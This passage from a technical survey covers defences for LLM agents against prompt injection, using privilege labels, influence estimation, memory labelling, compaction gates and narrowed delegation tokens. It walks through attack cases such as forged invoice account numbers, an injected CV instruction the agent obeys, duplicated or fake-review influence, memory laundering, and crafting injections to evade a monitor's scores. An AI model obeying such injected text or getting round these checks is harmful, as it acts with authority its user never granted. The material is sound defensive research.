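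The interpreter also treats an untrusted value as trusted once the program inserts it into text. The loop that retries failed plans can also leak information, because it runs outside the interpreter and doesn't track labels. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can reveal one yes-or-no fact about a secret, and repeated attempts can reveal the whole secret.

These are faults in one implementation, and a programmer could fix them. Garby and colleagues wrote a small language for agents and used the proof checker Lean to prove that its interpreter tracks labels correctly. To avoid the retry problem, their agent tests its plans against simulated tools until one works, and only then runs it on real data.

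### When the next step depends on the text

Some requests don't give the planner enough information to write a useful program. If Alice says "deal with whatever Bob needs", the right tool calls depend on Bob's email, which the planner can't read. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that most of the failures in their tests came from committing to a plan before seeing the data. An ordinary agent can add a step after an unexpected result, but CaMeL can follow only the branches its planner included in the program.

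AgentDojo results probably understate this drawback. According to *AgentDyn* (2026), only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way, so a defence can do well on the benchmark by making the agent stick to its first plan. An office assistant is likely to need to change its plan more often.

A planner can also get around the restriction and defeat its purpose. One AgentDojo task asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. In two of Garby and colleagues' runs without policies, the planner wrote a loop that read each instruction, chose the matching tool and called it. The plan was fixed and the planner never received the file's contents, but the file's author could call any tool in the loop, and the attacks in both runs succeeded.

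### Sub-agents that keep some of their tools

The isolated reader has no tools, even when the author of the text would be entitled to use them. Zhou and colleagues remove this restriction in their Language-Based Agent Control design. Their agent writes a Haskell program, which can start a sub-agent to read data and decide what to do next. The sub-agent can write and run its own programs, under rules at least as strict as its parent's.

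Each computation has a current label, which changes as the computation reads data, and every tool checks this label before doing anything. The `toLabeled` function runs the sub-agent as a separate computation, so what the sub-agent reads doesn't change the main agent's label. The result comes back sealed, and the main agent can either pass it to a tool that accepts sealed values and checks them, or open it and take on its label.

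For AgentDojo, Zhou and colleagues wrote a policy that is close to the authority bound. When a model reads untrusted data, its privileges drop to those of the data's source. If Alice's agent uses a sub-agent to read Bob's email, the sub-agent keeps only the privileges that Alice and Bob share. It can still arrange a meeting with Bob, even though the main agent couldn't have planned the steps in advance. The main agent keeps all of Alice's privileges for the rest of her request.

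With policies on, this system completed 8 to 10 of the 21 Slack tasks, depending on the model, compared with 4 to 6 for CaMeL. It took about three times as long to run, because it calls a model again whenever a sub-agent has to make a decision. Both systems resisted all 105 standard attacks even with their policies off, so we can learn little from those attacks about what the policies add.

Zhou and colleagues therefore simulated a model that always obeys an injection. Whenever a sub-agent received an attacker's text, they removed its real task, leaving that text as its only instructions. Between 16% and 42% of the attacks succeeded without policies, depending on the model, and none succeeded with them. This is good evidence that the protection doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack, at least for the tools and rules in the test.

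The design helps most when the text's author is allowed to take the next step, as Bob is when he asks for a meeting. It helps less with the supplier's invoice, because the sub-agent that reads it can only file a ticket.

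## Estimating which authors influenced an action

Under a conservative merge, Alice's agent can't tell Bob the meeting time once it has read an outside newsletter. If software could identify I, the set of authors who influenced a particular call, it could ignore everyone else, as in information-based access control. The bound would then be

B = P(user) ∩ (the privileges shared by every author in I)

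If the software wrongly includes someone in I, Alice may lose some work, but if it wrongly leaves someone out, that person may be able to use privileges they don't hold.

### Three meanings of influence

An author has counterfactual influence if different text from them could have changed the output. Noninterference rules out this kind of influence. But if prompt injection can fool the model, everyone it has read has counterfactual influence. For example, someone who emailed only "thanks" could instead have sent an injection that redirected a payment. A narrower test counts the sender only if removing the email as written would change the output. Removing a successful injection usually would, so the test can still catch attacks without counting the sender of the "thanks" email.

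A language model converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. To measure local sensitivity, software alters those numbers slightly and records how much the probabilities of the next token change. This is practical on a real model, but it can miss the effect of replacing the whole email. A model that is nearly certain of its answer may barely react to the small alteration and still give the opposite answer to a different email.

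Visible use depends on what the output contains. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts an input as reaching the output if the output copies or transforms it, or if the input determines a decision, a computed value or the format. A person or a model can judge this by reading the prompt and the output of one run.

These meanings can give different answers. Suppose Alice tells her agent to pay an invoice unless the supplier reports a delay, and the supplier's email doesn't mention one. An email reporting a delay would have stopped the payment, so the supplier has counterfactual influence. But removing the email would change nothing, and the payment shows no trace of it. Ignoring the supplier seems reasonable here, since Alice chose the default. If the goods are late, though, the supplier got paid by not mentioning the delay, and neither the removal test nor the visible-use test would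 detect that.

### Why software can't compute influence exactly

For programs in general, no method can always determine whether an input influences the output. Consider this program, where `p` is any other program:

```
run(p)
print(email)
```

The program prints the email if `p` finishes and prints nothing if `p` runs forever, so the email's author influences the output exactly when `p` finishes. A perfect test for influence would therefore reveal whether any given program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this in every case.

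A single call to a language model avoids this problem, because the model does a limited amount of arithmetic for each token and stops at a maximum length. Software could in principle try every possible email and compare the results, but with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, there are more than 10⁵¹⁷ possible emails of 100 tokens. The problem returns if the agent writes and runs its own programs.

The structure of the model offers no easy shortcut. Most current language models are transformers, which process text in layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. A head gives every earlier token i a score sᵢ and converts the scores into weights:

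weight of token i = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₜ))

The exponential function is always positive, so every token gets some weight, however small. (Some heads use only a window of recent tokens, but older text can still affect them through the tokens in between.) If the software counted every author whose text got any weight, it would count everyone.

For this reason, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) concludes that a conservative merge is the only safe assumption for now. It suggests three ways to improve on this: measuring how much information each input contributes, removing or changing inputs to see what happens, and understanding the model's internal computation well enough to track labels through it. Most methods built so far use one of the first two approaches or read the model's attention weights.

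### Generating the answer again from fewer inputs

In *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (2024), Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues propose keeping only the labels of the inputs that influenced an answer. As Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *RTBAS*, the method looks for the smallest set of inputs that produces a similar answer. If the system then uses the answer generated from that smaller set, the model wrote it without reading the omitted text, so the protection doesn't depend on measuring influence accurately.

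Finding the right set of documents is difficult because n documents have 2ⁿ possible subsets. An exhaustive search over ten emails could take 1,024 model calls. Grouping the documents by security level is faster but, according to Zhong and colleagues, still needs 16 to 64 extra calls with four to six levels. An office agent may need more groups than that because authors' privileges often have no ranking.

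In the version published in 2025, Siddiqui et al. tested the idea in an agent setting. In over 85% of cases, their method assigned the output a more permissive label than the model itself predicted when asked.

### RTBAS: hiding text that seems irrelevant

Zhong and colleagues replaced the search with a single prediction. Before the agent's model writes its next tool call, a screener predicts which parts of the conversation the model will need. In terms of privileges, RTBAS then does the following:

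1. It intersects the privileges attached to the parts that the screener selected. Call the result R.
2. It hides every part whose author lacks any privilege in R.
3. The model writes a tool call from what remains.
4. If the call needs a privilege outside R, the software asks the user to confirm it.

For the message about the meeting, the screener should select only Alice's request. The software would then hide the newsletter, and the agent would keep Alice's privileges. If Alice had asked the agent to send Bob a date from the newsletter, selecting only her request would be wrong. The model would have no date to send, so the task would fail, but the newsletter's author would gain nothing.

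Zhong and colleagues built two screeners. In one, a second language model reads the numbered parts of the conversation and lists those that matter. The other runs a small open model over the conversation and measures how strongly each part affects the output through attention. A small neural network then classifies the parts as relevant or irrelevant. The researchers trained and tested the network on data from 40 labelled AgentDojo cases, and it classified 81% of the test data correctly.

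RTBAS hides the text whose labels it deletes, so a mistake usually leads to an unnecessary confirmation or a failed task. An accuracy of 81% would be far too low if the software only deleted the labels. On AgentDojo, the system prevented every targeted attack and lost about 2% of task utility under attack.

An attacker can influence what the screener hides, so Zhong and colleagues are nearly, but not entirely, right that a screener's mistakes can't compromise security. Suppose Alice asks the agent to pay for an order, and Bob has written that the goods arrived damaged. The supplier's email causes the screener to mark only Alice's request as relevant. RTBAS then hides Bob's warning and the supplier's email, and the model makes the payment with Alice's full privileges. The supplier's email caused Bob's warning to be hidden from the model that wrote the call, even though that model never saw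 the email.

The published algorithm also appears to contain a misprint. Before the agent writes its final answer to the user, the algorithm creates the version with hidden text but then gives the model the full conversation. A builder should use the version with hidden text there too, or the answer could contain information that its label doesn't cover.

### Geometric Information Flow: measuring small changes

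*GIF* (Štorek, Holzer et al., June 2026) introduced Geometric Information Flow, which measures, in bits, how sensitive a model's output is to small changes in its input. For example, one could add a small amount of random noise to the embeddings of one email and look at the next token the model writes. If the token reveals a lot about the noise, the email strongly affects the output, but if it reveals nothing, the output isn't sensitive to small changes in the email.

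The exact amount is the mutual information between the noise and the token. Computing it would mean averaging the model's behaviour over every possible noise value, so GIF uses the model's slopes at the actual text. Let J describe how the model's internal state responds to a small change in the embeddings. W converts that state into a score for each possible token, and F describes how sensitive the resulting probabilities are to the scores. The method combines them as

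M = JᵀWᵀFWJ

and, for noise of variance τ, calculates

GIF = ½ log det(I + τM)

Here I is the identity matrix, not the set of authors. Štorek and colleagues prove that the true mutual information exceeds this value by at most an error that shrinks faster than τ as the noise gets smaller. The proof checker Lean has verified the proof. Computing M in full would be too slow for a large model, so the software estimates the total sensitivity from a few random directions.

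In one example, an agent screens job applicants, and one applicant's CV contains an instruction to recommend that applicant at a salary of $200,000. The agent obeys. GIF attributes 82 bits to the injected instruction, 27 to the employer's hiring criteria and 16 to the rest of the text.

GIF can also find influence that a benchmark misses. In one AgentDojo test, the agent read an injected instruction to send the contents of a particular email to the attacker. The agent wrote to the attacker's address but sent the wrong contents, so AgentDojo counted the attack as a failure. GIF attributed 31% of the information in the recipient's address to the injection.

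The theorem doesn't provide a safe threshold, though, and a score of 82 bits isn't proof of an attack, because an account number on a genuine invoice should also strongly affect a payment. Štorek and colleagues therefore use the scores mainly to rank passages. They show the top one to three to another language model, which decides whether to allow the call. This performed about as well as or better than giving a model the whole conversation, and it used 59–73% fewer tokens on AgentDojo and another prompt injection benchmark. But the final decision again depends on a language model that reads the attacker's text.

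### NeuroTaint: checking a log afterwards

Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, describe NeuroTaint, which looks for influence in an agent's log after the agent has acted. It searches for a source's content in each later tool call in four ways:

1. It adds a random marker to text when the agent receives it and looks for the marker in the call.
2. It looks for sequences of words or characters that the source and the call share.
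3. It compares their meanings, using a model that represents similar sentences by similar lists of numbers.
4. It repeats that comparison for smaller pieces of the source, since one malicious sentence may be a tiny part of a long page.

If none of these finds a match, NeuroTaint checks whether the source affected the decision without any of its text appearing in the call. It replaces the source with something neutral, such as "No relevant information found", and asks a language model whether the agent would still have made the call. The answer is a prediction, and the model also supplies the confidence score.

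Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios of their own, half of which contained a flow from an untrusted source to a sensitive tool. NeuroTaint found 187 of the 200 flows and raised 16 false alarms. In 40 of the scenarios, the source affected the decision without leaving recognisable text, and NeuroTaint found 37 of these.

The researchers also report that FIDES missed 92 flows, but this is weak evidence of how FIDES performs as Costa and colleagues designed it. A planner that merges all labels shouldn't miss a flow within a conversation. The version that Cai and colleagues tested raised no alarms in four of the 20 agent frameworks, even though half the scenarios in each contained a flow.

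NeuroTaint has no guaranteed limit on how many flows it will miss. It works from completed logs, so it can help a company investigate a suspicious payment but can't stop the payment.

### What Sightline proves about attention

Sightline (Xu et al., November 2026) is the most thorough attempt so far to estimate which inputs a model used. It starts with 13 mathematical results, all checked in Lean, several of which explain why simpler methods fail.

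One result gives attention a useful role. If a head gives an earlier token the weight a, then a small change to that token can alter the head's output by at most

a × c × (size of the change)

to a first approximation, where c depends on the head and the text. Following these limits through the layers shows that a small change can't affect the output unless attention provides a route for it. If no later token reads an email, even indirectly, the email has no local influence.

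A model can attend to text without being influenced by it. Suppose one attention head gives weight 0.6 to email A and 0.4 to email B, while another head reads A and subtracts exactly what the first head added from A. Both heads attend to A at least as much as to B, yet only B affects the result. A rule that always treats more attention as more influence would wrongly rank A as more influential than B.

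An email that receives very little attention isn't necessarily harmless either. Xu and colleagues construct a head that gives an input a weight of about two billionths, even though changing that input's value could draw nearly all the attention to it and reverse the output. They found nothing this extreme in their data. In the 8-billion-parameter model they examined most closely, at least 11 of the 1,152 heads gave every input that reached the output a weight of 1% or more.

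Sensitivity tests have a different problem. The effect they measure contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability of the token the model chose, so it is almost zero when the model is almost certain. Suppose a model has to answer "pay" or "refuse", and a number u summarises an email. The score for "pay" is 20u and the score for "refuse" is 0. At u = 1, the model is almost certain to answer "pay", and the logarithm of that probability changes at a rate of only about 0.00000004 per unit of u. At u = −1, the model answers "refuse", so the email determines the answer even though a sensitivity test finds almost no influence.

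This makes GIF unsuitable for clearing authors when the model makes a confident decision, though it doesn't contradict the theorem behind GIF, which covers only small changes. Confident decisions are common. For one in five outputs of that same 8-billion-parameter model, the alternatives to each chosen token had a combined probability that averaged less than 1%.

### How Sightline decides

Sightline runs the language model once over a completed prompt and output. For every attention head, it records the output's average attention to each input, the highest attention at any point, and the input's share of the attention to the whole prompt. With 1,152 heads, this gives 3,456 numbers per input. A simple statistical model, trained on examples, combines these numbers into a score. It can give some heads a negative weight, which lets it discount text that the language model read but didn't use.

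To turn the score into a yes-or-no answer, the software needs a threshold, and Sightline chooses it by the rate of missed flows that a builder will accept. Xu and colleagues group call sites, the places where a program calls a model, by repository family, meaning a code repository together with its copies. They draw one input that reached the output from each family and sort these inputs by score. With n families and a target miss rate α, they calculate

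k = ⌊α(n + 1)⌋

The threshold is the k-th lowest score, where k is the target rate times one more than the number of families, rounded down. With 1,000 families and a target of 1%, k is 10, so Sightline clears an input only if it scores below the tenth-lowest of the 1,000 examples. With fewer than 99 families at the same target, k is 0 and Sightline clears nothing.

The theorem bounds the chance of missing a flow at α for a call site drawn at random from the same kind of source as the examples. It holds for any scoring method, even a useless one, because a poor score leads to a threshold that clears very little.

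### Results on 2,103 repository families

Xu and colleagues tested Sightline on prompts from 2,103 repository families that it hadn't seen in training. Four open models each produced an output for every prompt, which gave 19,672 input-output pairs. Three other language models labelled whether the input in each pair had reached the output, and discussed their disagreements. The researchers couldn't record the values real users had entered, so a language model supplied plausible ones.

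A conservative merge was right about most of the inputs, since only 12–14% did not reach the output. The table shows what share of the remaining false connections each method removed with its threshold set for a 1% miss rate. The researchers wrote their own versions of the competing methods.

| Method | Qwen3-8B | Granite 4.2 3B | Gemma 4 E2B | Nemotron 3 Nano 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sightline | 65.6% | 58.5% | 61.6% | 43.9% |
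| RTBAS attention screener | 29.4% | 19.3% | 14.7% | 26.8% |
| Removing one input at a time | 14.1% | 18.9% | 18.3% | 13.2% |
| GIF, over 32 output tokens | 0.6% | 0.9% | 1.3% | 12.1% |

GIF does badly here because many confident outputs have scores near zero, and a threshold low enough to catch them excludes almost nothing.

Sightline's advantage over the other methods is large, but it removes labels from only about 5–9% of inputs, since most inputs did reach the output. The benefit could be greater for an office agent, whose context may contain dozens of old messages unrelated to the next call. The test prompts were much simpler, averaging fewer than two inputs per call site.

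Some of the other results don't depend on the three labelling models. The researchers put unusual names, numbers and web addresses into prompts and kept the 476 outputs that repeated them exactly. Sightline detected all 476 flows. Their version of the RTBAS screener found 42–77%, depending on the model. (RTBAS itself would have hidden the inputs that its screener missed.)

Sightline takes 0.12–0.20 seconds per call. It needs a model's attention weights, which companies don't provide for closed models, but an open model can read the closed model's prompt and output instead. When the researchers treated each of their four models as closed in turn, this worked about as well on average.

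### The test on an agent

Xu and colleagues also replayed AgentDojo runs in which a Qwen3-8B agent was under attack. They examined 120 of the agent's turns, with 517 possible connections between an input and a tool call, and set a target miss rate of 5%. Sightline removed 50.0% of the unnecessary labels, with a measured miss rate of 3.9%. The next-best method removed 38.3%.

The researchers then applied a policy like the one in FIDES, which blocks any consequential call with an untrusted label. None of the 34 attack calls got through. This is encouraging, but the sample is small. If the true chance of missing an attack call were 8%, 34 independent calls would produce no misses about 6% of the time. The test also measured labels rather than completed tasks, so it doesn't show how many more tasks the agent could have finished.

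### Two emails with the same account number

Suppose Alice asks her agent to pay an invoice, and two emails from outside the company give the same account number. A removal test takes out each email in turn:

| Emails the model can read | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Both | Pays the account |
| Only the first | Pays the account |
| Only the second | Pays the account |
| Neither | Asks Alice for the account number |

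Removing either email alone changes nothing, so by this test, neither author influenced the payment. If the software then left both authors out of the bound, the agent would pay with Alice's full privileges. An attacker can cause this by sending the same instruction from two addresses. Xu and colleagues prove that, in general, removing one of several copies of a text has no effect if any one copy is enough to produce the output.

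Their experiments show the same failure. They added two extra copies of an input to the prompt and tested whether each method ranked the original above an unrelated passage. Removing one input at a time succeeded 54.0–68.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 99.0–100.0% for Sightline.

NeuroTaint would probably find both emails in this example, because the account number appears in the payment call. It would have more trouble with two emails that each persuade the agent to forward Alice's mail but leave no text in the call. NeuroTaint replaces one source at a time, so for each email, the model judging the result could correctly answer that the agent would have forwarded the mail without it.

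Software can avoid the mistake by removing groups of emails together, but it may have to try many groups. Ten emails form 45 possible pairs and 120 possible groups of three.

### Two hundred reviews

Influence can also be spread over so many texts that each one hardly matters. Suppose Alice asks her agent to order from a shop if its average rating is at least 4.0. The shop has 200 reviews. Its owner secretly wrote 50 of them and gave five stars each time, while the other 150 average 3.8. The overall average is

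(150 × 3.8 + 50 × 5) / 200 = 4.1

so the agent places the order. Removing one of the owner's reviews lowers the average by less than 0.005. Even removing 20 of them leaves it at 4.0, and the agent still orders. Removing all 50 lowers it to 3.8, and the agent doesn't.

A test that examines one review at a time would clear all 200, even though the owner decided the outcome. The software should combine the reviews by author before it measures influence. This is fairly easy with GIF, because its estimate of total sensitivity for several passages is the sum of its estimates for each one. A removal test has to take out all of an author's text at once.

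Grouping works only if the software can identify who wrote each text. If the owner used 50 accounts, the reviews are labeled as the work of 50 people, each with very little influence. Sightline's tests with copied text don't cover this case, because one copy was enough to produce the output in those tests, while no single review is enough here.

Counting every reviewer is safe, but the bound would then block the order even if all the reviews were genuine, because none of the reviewers can place orders for Alice's company. In this example, an author's small influence doesn't justify leaving that author out.

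### What a 1% miss rate allows

A 1% miss rate sounds low, but an agent processes many inputs. If 50 inputs each reach a tool call and each has an independent 1% chance of being missed, the chance of at least one miss is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

With the 5% target from the agent test, it is about 92%. Sightline tends to miss inputs from the same call site together, so real misses aren't independent and the true figures could be quite different. A miss causes harm only if the missed author lacks a privilege that the call needs. Still, a 1% miss rate doesn't mean a 1% chance that something will go wrong in a working day.

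The miss rate is also an average, and it is higher for some kinds of output. In an analysis with a 5% target, Sightline missed 10.1% of the flows into the most confident fifth of outputs, which often includes short decisions such as "approve". Setting a separate threshold for each confidence level fixes this particular problem. With a 1% target, separate thresholds kept the miss rate below 1% at every level, and Sightline still removed 42.5–61.0% of the false connections.

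Attackers are a more serious problem. The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that the new repository family could trade places with any of the families used to set the threshold without changing the statistics. An email written to deceive the agent violates this assumption because it isn't a random example. An attacker could run Sightline on an open model, try thousands of versions of an injection, and send one that controls the agent but gets a low score. Xu and colleagues didn't test such attacks, but they proved that an input can get almost no attention and still determine the output, so mathematics alone doesn't rule them out.

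### Checking an estimate by leaving text out

A builder can avoid relying on these estimates by generating the call again, as Siddiqui and colleagues propose. The authority bound makes this much cheaper than a search through every possible set of inputs, because the software already knows which privilege the proposed call needs. It can work as follows:

1. The model proposes a call that needs privilege r.
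2. The software removes all text influenced by anyone who lacks r, including the model's own earlier replies if they carry that person's label.
3. The model chooses its next step from the remaining text.
4. If it proposes a call that needs only r, the software runs this new call and discards the original.

Every author whose text remains holds r, so the new call satisfies the bound without any measurement of influence. The choice of what to remove depends on the labels and r, not on a screener's opinion of the text. An outsider might trigger the second attempt but can't write any part of the input that produces the new call. The software must keep a trusted record of completed actions, because a model whose input omits an earlier payment might make it again.

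This would let Alice's agent tell Bob about the meeting after reading the newsletter, though it requires one extra model call. It also handles the repeated account number correctly. If a colleague who may make payments has sent the same number as the supplier, the agent can pay based on the colleague's email alone. If both emails came from outsiders, the software removes both and the agent has to ask Alice.

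The method can't help when an action actually depends on someone who lacks the required privilege. The agent needs the supplier's invoice to determine how much to pay, and it needs the reviews to check the rating. Even a perfect measure of influence would block these actions, because the supplier and the reviewers did influence them.

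## Keeping the limit through memory, summaries and delegation

Leaving out a stranger's text and regenerating the call works only while the software has a record of who wrote what. Long-running agents easily lose that record because they save notes, shorten old conversations and hand work to other agents, and a model may reword someone else's text each time.

Suppose the supplier's email on Monday contains a forged account number, 4471, and the monitor correctly limits Alice's agent to filing tickets. The agent then saves a note that the supplier's account is 4471. On Tuesday the agent starts a new session with all of Alice's privileges and opens the note. If the memory store records only that Alice's agent wrote the note, the monitor finds no outside author and allows a payment to 4471.

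The same thing can happen without a second session. In a long conversation, the software may replace the earlier messages with a summary that mentions account 4471, and treat the summary as Alice's words. Or the agent may ask a separate payments agent to send $4,900 to 4471, and the payments agent may treat this as Alice's request. In both cases, the monitor still applies the rule correctly, but to a list of authors that no longer includes the supplier.

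With a conservative merge, the note, the summary and the request would all carry the label P(Alice) ∩ P(supplier). The hard part is keeping that label attached to the text when it moves.

### Labelling a memory when the agent saves it

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) calls any step that hides a memory's untrusted origin "laundering". This can happen when an agent paraphrases a stranger's text in its own note, when a trusted tool returns text that a stranger put into it, or when an attacker plants several notes that seem to confirm one another.

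Louck's system, TMA-NM, labels each memory when the agent saves it, based on the channel the text came through and not on its wording. Text from the user or a trusted tool can support an action, the agent's own notes can only inform an answer, and outside text can't authorise anything. A note that draws on outside text stays untrusted, however harmless it sounds. If the monitor can't inspect a tool's internals, it gives the tool's output the label of the least trusted input. To apply the authority limit, a builder would store the note's list of authors instead of one of these levels.

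An untrusted value can support an action again if at least two independent trusted principals, such as a company registry and a bank, confirm it, or if the user authorises that exact action. The user's authorisation is valid once and covers a particular tool, value and amount, so nobody can change the payee after the user agrees.

Louck tested the design with a model checker, which explores every state that a small version of a system can reach. With three stored items and up to two sessions, there were 3,270 such states, and no untrusted item caused a consequential action without confirmation in any of them. The checker also verified that no single step can break the safety property. When labelling at the time of saving was switched off, the checker found an attack. Louck extends the safety result to any number of items and sessions with an argument worked out by hand, which no software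 has checked. All of this assumes that the labels are correct to begin with.

The confirmation rule covers a value but not the decision to use it. A registry and a bank can both confirm that an account belongs to the supplier without confirming that Alice owes the supplier anything. A planted note with an instruction to pay the usual account again could therefore pass.

In tests on eight models, laundering attacks succeeded 68% of the time without a defence and never with TMA-NM. Louck reports that the agent lost no usefulness, but counts only legitimate actions that trusted sources had already confirmed. Every legitimate action that relied on unconfirmed outside information needed the user's approval. The comparison with FIDES and CaMeL is also weak, because Louck's stand-in for them assumes that stored memories are clean, whereas FIDES labels whatever a tool saves.

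The labels also survived in Mem0, a widely available memory system that rewrites notes as it stores them. Attackers succeeded in 50% of episodes without protection and in none with TMA-NM. Mem0 could reword a note but not change its label, because the monitor kept the labels in a separate record.

### Checking a plan that uses yesterday's results

*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) uses an example much like Alice's. On Monday, a user asks an agent to keep the details of an Acme invoice, which contains an attacker's account number. On Tuesday, the user tells it to "pay the invoice we discussed yesterday". The agent has to find the invoice again without letting its text influence the agent's plan.

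SPA handles Tuesday's request as follows:

1. A planner reads the request and a short description of each stored result, but not the result itself.
2. It writes a complete plan in a restricted language, before any tool runs.
3. A checker loads the stored labels and follows them through every step, branch and loop. It rejects the plan if an untrusted value could reach a tool that requires a trusted one.
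4. Ordinary software runs the plan exactly as checked and stores each new result with its label.

The supplier can't hide instructions in the description, because Monday's planner wrote it before any tool had fetched the invoice. If the checker rejects a plan, SPA drops the request. CaMeLoT sends a rejected plan back for revision, but Girrens and Wang avoid revision because a planner could keep adjusting an unsafe plan until it passed.

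Girrens and Wang tested SPA by splitting each of AgentDojo's 97 tasks into two to five successive requests. The table compares SPA with and without its label checks. The task completion figures come from runs without an attack.

| Test | Label checks | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original AgentDojo | Off | 0.4% | 53.0% |
| Original AgentDojo | On | 0.0% | 29.0% |
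| Several requests | Off | 0.3% | 62.5% |
| Several requests | On | 0.2% | 35.3% |

The label checks reduced task completion by 24 to 27 percentage points and stopped almost no attacks that the fixed plan hadn't already stopped. This doesn't show that the checks are useless, because the attacks were a poor test of stored text. Even when the researchers let later planners read the stored values directly, only 0.6% of attacks succeeded, and Girrens and Wang acknowledge that the attack only weakly tests delayed memory poisoning. The loss of useful work is much clearer. As with CaMeL, it happens because the checker rejects plans that act on outside information, regardless of how old that information is.

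### When a summary takes the user's place

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When a conversation approaches that limit, the software around the model asks a model to summarise the earlier messages and continues from the summary. This is called compaction. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in the coding agents Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI. The software inserted the summary as a user message every time.

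This is dangerous if a security check uses the latest user message as its instructions. In Progent, for example, a model turns the user's request into a list of permitted tool calls, which ordinary code then enforces. Fei and colleagues had the model write a new list for every request, because when the list was fixed at the start, agents given a second task completed it in only 7 of 60 cases, instead of 41. After compaction, the model that writes the list reads the summary as if the user had written it.

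In one experiment, the user gave the agent the landlord's account number and asked what was in a notice. The notice came from an attacker and contained a different account number, with no instruction to pay it. After the conversation was compacted into a summary, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. When Progent's list was written from the summary, it allowed payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases with one model and 59% with another. Lists written from the user's own messages never allowed that payment.

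A more careful summariser doesn't solve this. Newer models flagged an injected instruction as suspicious in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept the attacker's details, but they rarely flagged an account number presented as ordinary data. Fei and colleagues prove that this weakness is unavoidable for any system that sees only text. Let p(genuine) be the chance that the system allows a call using a value from a genuine record, and p(forged) the chance for a forged one. Then

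p(genuine) − p(forged) ≤ d

where d measures how different the two kinds of record are, from 0 if they are statistically identical to 1 if software could always tell them apart. An attacker who copies the format of a real notice can bring d close to 0, and the system then has to accept nearly as many forgeries as genuine notices. (Buckley and Schroeder de Witt's proof about fixed filters rests on a similar pair of identical texts.)

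Leaving the account number out of the summary isn't enough either, because the model may then write a rule that allows payments without restricting the recipient. For this reason, 78 of 410 banking policies still allowed the attacker's transfer after the summary had dropped the account number.

The remedy that Fei and colleagues propose gives the agent and the security check different inputs. The agent reads the summary. The security check receives only the user's messages, word for word, and works like this:

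1. When a user message arrives, the software attaches a code calculated from the message and a secret key. Nobody without the key can produce a valid code for other text.
2. At compaction, the software copies all the user's messages unchanged and signs the complete list in order.
3. Before Progent writes a new list of permissions, a gate verifies every code, the order of the messages and their number.
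4. If anything is wrong, the gate passes on nothing and the agent gets no permissions for that request.

The order and number matter because an attacker could otherwise repeat an old request to pay or remove a later message that cancelled it. Eight kinds of attack on the gate all failed, and verification took less than half a millisecond. In 40 AgentDojo episodes under attack, seven attacks succeeded after compaction without the gate. None succeeded when the gate was used and the agent read the summary. The agent completed 9 of the user's tasks without the gate and 13 or 19 with it, depending on where the software placed the summary. In the same episodes without compaction, it completed 27.

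OpenAI uses a simpler version in Codex's reviewer, which has attributed these summaries to the assistant instead of the user since October 2026. Fei and colleagues built a similar filter, which matched the gate as long as everything stayed inside one program. It failed when the agent could edit the file that stored the session, because an attacker could get the agent to copy old user messages back in.

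The gate protects what Alice said, but it doesn't label what the agent reads. If Alice asks for payment to the account on the invoice, the supplier determines which account that is, so the monitor still needs the summary's list of authors. A single summary of everything also makes the restriction permanent, because the software can no longer remove the supplier's part. Writing a separate summary for each set of authors, from their text alone, would let the software remove that part later, but it would require more model calls.

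### Passing on a narrower token

When one agent gives work to another, the simplest approach is to pass on its login credentials. In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) found that three popular toolkits for building agents, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, do nothing by default to narrow a sub-agent's authority. The Model Context Protocol's authorisation rules limit a credential to one server but don't narrow it at each handover either. In a simulation with 8,100 possible actions, a hijacked sub-agent could perform all of them with shared credentials, but only 1.5 on average with credentials narrowed to its task. Dantuluri and Sundi work for a company that sells this kind of protection, but the basic result follows from the design and depends little on their simulation.

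Capabilities are a natural way to do the narrowing, because a token can carry its own restrictions. Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher (2026), in *CAPMAS*, use a kind of token called a Macaroon, which any holder can restrict further without contacting the service that issued it. The token contains a list of restrictions and one signature, and each new signature depends on the one before:

```
s0 = HMAC(secret, request number)
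s1 = HMAC(s0, "permit: read invoices, pay")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "permit: read invoices")
```

HMAC is a calculation that nobody can practically reverse. An agent that receives the token with signature `s2` can add another restriction and calculate `s3`. But it can't remove the last restriction, because that would require `s1`, which it can't work out from `s2`. The identity service that issued the token has the secret, so it can recalculate all the signatures before a tool runs. It then allows only actions that appear in every `permit` line and that the user and every agent in the chain are allowed to take.

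CAPMAS also narrows the first token before any agent receives it. A small model compares the user's request with descriptions of the available operations and selects a limited number of them. Choosing from more than 3,100 operations, it found every privilege the request needed about 91% of the time. The other requests would start without at least one privilege they needed.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, issue a separate short-lived token for each approved use of a tool. An agent can delegate a token only within the same session and only under these conditions:

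- the action and the resource stay the same;
- the number of permitted calls and the expiry time don't increase;
- the number of further handovers allowed goes down by at least one.

The last condition guarantees that every chain ends. Before running a call, a gateway checks the signatures and limits at every handover, back to the original token.

### The author who isn't in the chain

Suppose Alice asks her agent to deal with the invoice, and her agent asks a payments agent to pay it. Both agents may make payments for Alice. The delegation limit is

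P(Alice) ∩ P(Alice's agent) ∩ P(payments agent)

and it includes the payment. The supplier doesn't appear in it, because the supplier never asked anyone to do anything. Alice's agent merely read the supplier's email. In the terms of Abadi and colleagues' calculus, the chain records who is acting for Alice and leaves out whom they are quoting.

The authority bound has the opposite weakness. If only Alice's words influenced the request, it would let the payments agent read her mail, which that agent has no reason to do. A builder therefore needs both limits. For principals c₁ to cₘ in the chain and authors a₁ to aₙ, the combined bound is

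B = P(c₁) ∩ … ∩ P(cₘ) ∩ P(a₁) ∩ … ∩ P(aₙ)

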